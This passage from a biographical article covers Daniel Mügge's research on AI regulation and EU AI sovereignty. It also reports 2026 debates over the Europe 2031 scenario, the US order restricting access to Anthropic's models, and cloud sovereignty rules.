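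Smaller countries have fewer options. In the 2022 essay, Mügge suggested that those wanting strict rules could line up behind a large jurisdiction with similar views, such as the EU. He also thought that countries courted by both the United States and China had some leverage. In his later handbook chapter, *Regulatory interdependence in AI* (2024), he is more pessimistic, concluding that most jurisdictions end up as rule takers, whatever their formal legal authority. A small country can pass any AI law it likes, but foreign companies may not think its market is worth making a special version of their products for. The country must then accept products built to someone else's rules or do without them. In the chapter, Mügge counts the EU, along with the United States and China, among the powers that put others in this position.

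### When regulation becomes a security matter

Choosing an approach for each application requires agreement on what kind of problem it poses. In the November 2021 post, Mügge was confident that people could agree. He wrote that the resilience of AI-powered infrastructure concerned NATO, while rules for Twitter's algorithms or automated loans were "not security-relevant at all". Fourteen months later he argued that no technology has a fixed relevance to security, and that what counts as a security matter is a political decision.

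He made this argument in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. The special issue's editors argued that European states increasingly provide security by writing rules for private companies instead of using their own capacities. Mügge agreed, but thought security concerns were also shaping rules that had mostly served commercial aims. This is a form of securitisation, which means treating a policy matter as a security question and so changing who decides it and on what grounds.

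AI is easily treated as a security matter, because officials who are unsure how a technology will be used may treat it as one just in case. Hospitals and armies can both use AI systems that identify objects or monitor large amounts of data, and nobody knows what the next systems will do. Nuclear power, by contrast, has had the same two main uses for decades, energy and weapons, and people can tell them apart.

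Governments also depend on companies to tell them what AI can do. With most technologies governments eventually catch up, but Mügge thought AI was changing so fast that its developers would always know more. Officials may then be unable to judge even what advice they need, which makes it easier to sell them systems they don't need or talk them into unnecessary rules. In his work on accounting, uncertainty had made regulators waver, but with AI it helps anyone with a plausible story about a threat to persuade them.

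Mügge saw security arguments entering the AI Act from two directions, one of which was policing. The Commission proposed to ban public authorities from most uses of facial recognition and similar techniques in public spaces but made exceptions for law enforcement, which dismayed privacy advocates and members of the European Parliament.

The other was the rivalry between the United States and China. The EU had presented its approach as "human-centric", in contrast to the freedom that American companies enjoy and to the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance. Many Americans regarded AI mainly as a race with China. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI said the loser of that race would be vulnerable to the winner. Mügge read the commission's report as implying that Europe should take a subordinate role in an American-led alliance. *Injecting Security into European Tech Policy*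 (2023), from the Washington think tank CEPA, is a milder example. It argues that the transatlantic alliance depends on deep coordination on technology rules, and regrets that the two sides are diverging.

If this view prevailed, Mügge expected the EU to align its rules closely with American ones, share less knowledge with the rest of the world, and lose the chance to develop its own approach. Bargaining would also change, because commercial regulators look for deals that benefit both sides, while governments focused on security also worry about who gains more. Market size, the EU's main source of power, would matter less and military capability more. Russia, for example, matters little as a buyer or seller of digital technology, but governments had to take its cyber capabilities seriously even before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

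The Commission might still gain power over the member states, because trade and product rules, its core responsibilities, would become part of security policy. But it would be less free to use those rules. If the EU decides who may enter the European market on security grounds, it can no longer offer entry in exchange for concessions on other issues. NATO would also gain influence over questions that the Commission had largely handled alone.

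The Commission had tried to avoid all this by leaving military AI out of its proposal. "To no avail, it seems," Mügge wrote, because so many civilian systems also have military uses. He offers little direct evidence for this conclusion, relying on policy documents and other scholars' work. Security arguments clearly shaped the draft's police exceptions, but he identifies no clause that the Commission changed for the sake of the American alliance. He called the struggle undecided.

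Since then, security concerns have become more influential within Europe. In *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, Prabu and Wisniak (2026) argue that the final AI Act's broad exemptions for national security leave much biometric surveillance largely unregulated.

The transatlantic alliance has made less progress. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, find that American hostility in 2025 sped up the EU's efforts to end its dependence on Silicon Valley. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists unpredictable American policy as one of the barriers to closer cooperation. It also points out that American export controls on AI, though largely aimed at China, have profound implications for Europe's plans. American security policy can therefore limit what Europeans do with AI even if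 they never join an alliance.

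## AI sovereignty, The AI Matrix and current roles, 2024 to 2026

One answer to American leverage is to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had been promising this for years, often under the slogan "AI made in Europe", when Mügge published *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024). He argued that AI sovereignty, the aim of deciding for oneself how to build and use AI, obscures the tensions in actual policy because people can mean conflicting things by it. A software company hoping for subsidies and a campaigner who wants to rein in software companies can both support it, but they will disagree as soon as the EU has to spend money or write a law.

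### Three choices behind one slogan

Mügge identified three choices that the slogan hides. One is whether the EU wants independence from other AI powers, which he calls jurisdictional sovereignty, or more control for its citizens over technology companies, which he calls citizen sovereignty. In the first case, European governments and companies are allies against the United States and China, while in the second, governments put citizens first and push back against companies where necessary. If a city replaced an American system for screening benefit claims with a French one, the EU would be a little more independent of the United States, but claimants might have no more say in how the system judges them.

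The EU also has to decide whether it wants to win the AI race or leave it. If prosperity depends on AI and the winner takes all, Europe should try to outrun its rivals. But someone who thinks the real problems are inequality, dumbed-down jobs and environmental damage may want independence so that Europe can ignore the race and deal with those problems.

The remaining choice is whether AI sovereignty should benefit only Europeans. The EU often invokes European values, which formally include a commitment to people without an EU passport. Mügge argued that if the EU took this commitment seriously, it would pay attention to the environmental damage its AI causes abroad, stop drawing AI specialists away from poorer countries, and limit the outsourcing of the most degrading work in the AI supply chain.

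Mügge studied the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and the negotiations over the AI Act to find out what the EU had chosen. He summarised the results on a London School of Economics blog, writing that the strategy papers were clear on all three points. The Commission wanted public authorities and European companies to join forces, and hardly criticised the commercial motives behind AI. Its 2020 White Paper described an ongoing "race for global leadership", and the Commission wanted to spread AI through society faster so that Europe could catch up. It knew that AI uses up raw materials and electricity but had little interest in slowing down or changing course because of this, and it barely considered people outside Europe.

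The AI Act negotiations are better evidence than strategy papers, which are perhaps not the fairest test because a plan for building up an industry will rarely dwell on reasons to hold it back. In the negotiations, the European Parliament did propose an alternative, with amendments that at least mentioned environmental damage and the people who lose out from digitalisation. Little of this survived in the final law, and Mügge found that what did survive lacked "concreteness and teeth".

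The three choices are also more connected than they look. A government that believes it is in a race will naturally side with its own companies and put its own people first, so this belief may explain most of what Mügge found. He would not accept it as an excuse, because his main conclusion is that the EU's course followed from political choices and not simply from the technology, and the decision to race was also a political choice.

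### Protecting individuals and protecting society

The AI Act restrains companies, which seems to count against the charge that the EU neglects its citizens. In a March 2025 interview with the University of Amsterdam, Mügge credited the Act with forbidding AI designed to manipulate people and with trying to prevent discrimination by automated hiring systems. In his view, however, it mostly protects individual rights and does little about AI's effects on society as a whole. His main example was misinformation and its effect on democracy.

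When a hiring program rejects a woman because of her sex, there is a victim, a decision and a company that made or used the program. A flood of false stories before an election may do more damage, but it is hard to name a person whose rights it has violated. Mügge also complained that the new rules do not let society steer digitalisation in a direction that is good for everyone. This demand for citizen sovereignty goes well beyond protection, and he did not explain which rules would meet it. The contrast with the existing law is only partial, since he listed duties on powerful models such as ChatGPT among the Act's main elements.

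By then the political mood in Brussels had turned against regulation, and some policymakers wanted to loosen the Act to help European technology companies compete. Mügge replied that the United States, whose growth they envied, also had extreme inequality, high stress and lower life expectancy.

### Useful, useless and harmful innovation

That same month, in *AI & Innovation*, Mügge (2025) questioned every step of the economic argument for loosening the rules. The argument was roughly that innovation in AI raises productivity, productivity brings growth and competitiveness, and these make people better off.

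Some innovation clearly helps, such as AI that saves energy in factories or improves forecasts of extreme weather, but some is useless or harmful. Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed the industry with a new model, Mark Zuckerberg promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI at Meta, and its share price rose. Mügge attributed the rise to investors expecting better-targeted advertising. He argued that much advertising creates desires that people would be happier without. His other examples of harm were algorithms that squeeze small sellers on Amazon's marketplace, and jobs that become more stressful and less enjoyable as AI removes human contact from them. In *AI Is Threatening More Than Just Creative Jobs*, a separate essay for the magazine Social Europe, he warned that automating creativity may devalue human expression.

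Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness presented weak growth as central evidence that Europe was falling behind. Mügge, who had spent years studying GDP, responded with cases in which GDP and welfare differ. Americans spent more than $80 billion on diabetes drugs in 2023, all of which counts as output, although a healthier country that did not need the drugs would hardly be poorer. If a city builds good bicycle paths, fewer people need cars and GDP falls, even though people get around just as well and with less pollution. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours than Americans, and GDP does not include what they do with the free time.

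These examples show that growth figures are a poor guide to welfare. They do not show that Europe's slow growth is harmless, because pensions and hospitals depend on taxes, which governments collect on income but not on leisure.

Mügge wanted governments to support AI with real social value and ignore the rest, however profitable. He said this does not mean picking winners, but it is hard to see how it could avoid that, because an official would have to decide that a factory robot deserves public money and an advertising system does not. His own research had shown how contentious it is to define even unemployment, and "social utility", his proposed goal for AI policy, is much vaguer.

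Mügge's assessment of the technology in the essay has dated faster. He expected an improved ChatGPT to transform a few industries, such as insurance, and affect many others much less. He thought robots might matter more. He also thought many of the most productive uses of AI would need only small, efficient systems, so the race between OpenAI and DeepSeek was "a big distraction" as far as productivity was concerned. By the summer of 2026, governments were treating access to the largest models as a question of national security.

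### The AI Matrix

Mügge brought many of these arguments together in *The AI Matrix* (Mügge, Paul and Stan, 2025), a short book for general readers as well as academics. His co-authors were Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, and Vali Stan, a research assistant in Amsterdam who has since moved to University College London. An open-access edition appeared first. The publisher released the paperback on 16 December 2025 with a 2026 imprint date, and the launch followed in February 2026.

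The book opens with the case against AI hype and then covers the technology's long history and many forms. Its third chapter deals with American AI and the Chinese challenge. The next three cover AI's uneven effects between and within industries, on workers, and in the rest of the world. The last chapter considers possible futures.

Its main argument is that AI's effects depend on who owns it, what the owners want from it and who can pay, and that AI is not an outside force to which economies must adapt. Companies seeking profit and governments competing for power have shaped it from the start, so it tends to reinforce the existing ranking of industries, workers and countries. Large technology companies use their data and infrastructure to stay dominant, while the rivalry between the United States and China makes other countries more dependent on one or the other.

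The effects still differ from place to place. University of Bergen's *New book unpacks the global politics of AI tech transformation* reports that the three authors explain these differences by comparing AI to a beam of light passing through a prism. The beam is the common pattern of extraction, exploitation and concentrated power, with its centres in the United States and China. The prism is everything that varies locally, such as institutions, ideas about technology, geopolitical manoeuvring and resistance. A car-parts maker in Germany and a farmer in Kenya, for instance, may both come to rely on software from the same few companies, but under different laws and with different alternatives.

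The image helps in comparing countries, but it also makes the theory hard to refute. A proponent can attribute worsening inequality to the beam and any other outcome to the prism bending the light. Testing the argument would require specifying in advance which institutions or what kind of resistance should make a difference, and how large that difference should be.

*The AI Matrix* also objects to sweeping stories about AI, whether they predict general prosperity or mass unemployment. It argues that such stories make governments look powerless, hide how unevenly AI spreads, and help to justify the race between a few powerful states and their technology companies. According to Stan's announcement of the book to other internet researchers, the rush to adopt AI had pushed aside questions such as where the race leaves countries outside the United States, China and Europe, and what to make of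 local resistance.

At the launch, Mügge told the University of Amsterdam that people should stop thinking of AI as a "technological meteor" that has struck the planet. He complained that people use one word for very different technologies, and that they overlook the thousands of badly paid "click workers" who clean the data. While writing, he had been struck most by how few companies, in how few countries, control a technology that so many people describe as the future of society, and he found this "kind of scary".

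Mügge concluded that societies can shape AI and simply say no where it does not make people better off. The concentrated power the book describes makes this harder than it sounds. A school can refuse a chatbot and a city can refuse facial recognition, but a small country can refuse much less, as he had argued in his handbook chapter on rule takers. No country can prevent others from building systems that affect it anyway.

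### Independence without a race

Mügge has nevertheless come to support part of the sovereignty agenda. In the March 2025 interview, he said the EU must invest in its own technology industry and develop critical technologies at home instead of importing them. This seems odd given that he had recently criticised the Commission for putting jurisdictional sovereignty first and doubts that Europe should be racing at all.

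Donald Trump's return to the White House partly explains the interest in AI sovereignty. In *AI & Innovation*, Mügge wrote that Trump was happy to bully his closest allies and that dependence on American technology invited extortion. But Mügge wanted substitutes only for critical systems. Nobody would come to real harm if Microsoft's game Candy Crush disappeared from iPhones, but thousands of companies and millions of citizens would be dangerously exposed if Microsoft withheld the next security updates for Teams.

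This largely resolves the contradiction. Europe needs only a working substitute to withstand a threat over Teams, so it can become safer without making the best such program in the world. Mügge accepts that a substitute may cost more. He thinks tariffs have already weakened the old argument that an economy must be cheaper than all others to survive.

One difficulty for Mügge's approach is that European AI runs largely on American hardware and money. The EU cannot cut this "umbilical cord" if its companies are to keep progressing, according to *EU AI-policy*, CEMES's announcement of his 2025 keynote in Copenhagen. In the lecture, he also asked whether the argument over sovereignty and the American alliance was distracting Europeans from deciding what AI future they want. A second difficulty is that the list of critical systems can change. His approach works if the most advanced models stay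 off that list, but events in June 2026 suggested that they would not.

### The case for competing at the frontier

That month eight researchers, investors and think-tank staff published *Europe 2031*, a story about a young Commission official and her friend, who has founded a company in Silicon Valley. The early chapters draw on real events, and the story becomes a forecast from mid-2026. Europe falls behind in AI, American and Chinese buyers make offers for its industry, and the official emigrates to the United States. The authors wanted to persuade Europeans that they must compete at the frontier (the most capable models and the computing power behind them).

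In the story, Europe loses access to the best American models in 2029. Within days of its publication, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to restrict access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, discussed the order with Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario. Negele thought the government had partly wanted to punish Anthropic, with which it was already in conflict, but was also genuinely worried about security, because users might get around a model's safeguards.

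The order confirmed Mügge's warning about dependence, but it also weakened his case for ignoring the race. One of the models it affected was Mythos, which is exceptionally good at cybersecurity. According to *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the spread of such models could expose many of the systems that protect data, money and infrastructure. Defenders had begun to use Mythos to find and fix vulnerabilities, and the order disrupted their work. For them, losing the model was much more like losing security updates for Teams than losing Candy Crush. A European substitute that is good enough for other uses may be too weak to defend against attackers, who will use the best model they can get.

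Negele distinguishes competitiveness, meaning how much value an economy creates, from sovereignty, which he describes as whether somebody else can "pull the rug from under you". He proposes building far more computing power in Europe, with American companies doing it if European ones will not. If Washington then cut off access to American models, Europe could threaten to shut down the data centres on its soil.

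Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, argued against him in the same discussion. The scenario calls for about 15 per cent of the world's computing power to be in Europe by 2031, which she said would require as much additional electricity as Germany used in 2024. In her view, the plan also works only if larger models keep getting better, rivals cannot catch up with the leader, and most of the profit goes to the leader. The first assumption has held so far, but the others are less certain. If several companies sell models of similar quality, Europe can buy from any of them. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Kaltheuner (2026) objected that the scenario asks Europe to give up sovereignty, climate goals and labour laws in exchange for access to the best models.

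Like Mügge, Kaltheuner thinks that Europe should first decide what it wants AI for, and that AI is not inevitable. She also doubted that a US government which had made decisions against its own economic interest would respond to Negele's threat. Carrying out the threat would also hurt Europe, because European hospitals and companies would presumably be using the same data centres that were shut down.

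Europe could instead build its own frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* quotes an EU action plan that now calls for "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities", and treats this call as a belated admission that writing rules is not the same as shaping the future. Such models would be a more direct response to the American order than rented data centres, but building them would also commit Europe to the race that Mügge wants it to avoid.

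His co-author Stan has examined what the Commission means by sovereignty in practice. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a law that sorts cloud providers into four levels of sovereignty for public contracts. In *Does Europe Really Have a Plan for Tech Sovereignty?*, Rikap and Stan (2026) point out that even the strictest level admits Microsoft, Amazon and Google through foreign-owned European subsidiaries, provided these are formally separate and keep data, staff and control in Europe. They also counted 3,609 agreements for AI or cloud services between EU member states and these three companies, worth €10.8 billion. In 2024 Mügge had criticised the EU for putting independence from foreign powers before power for its citizens. On this evidence, the EU is not achieving much independence either.

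### Current roles

In late 2026 Mügge still holds the chair in political arithmetic at the University of Amsterdam and leads RegulAite. He also co-founded AI & Politics, a research platform and one of the university's research priority areas.
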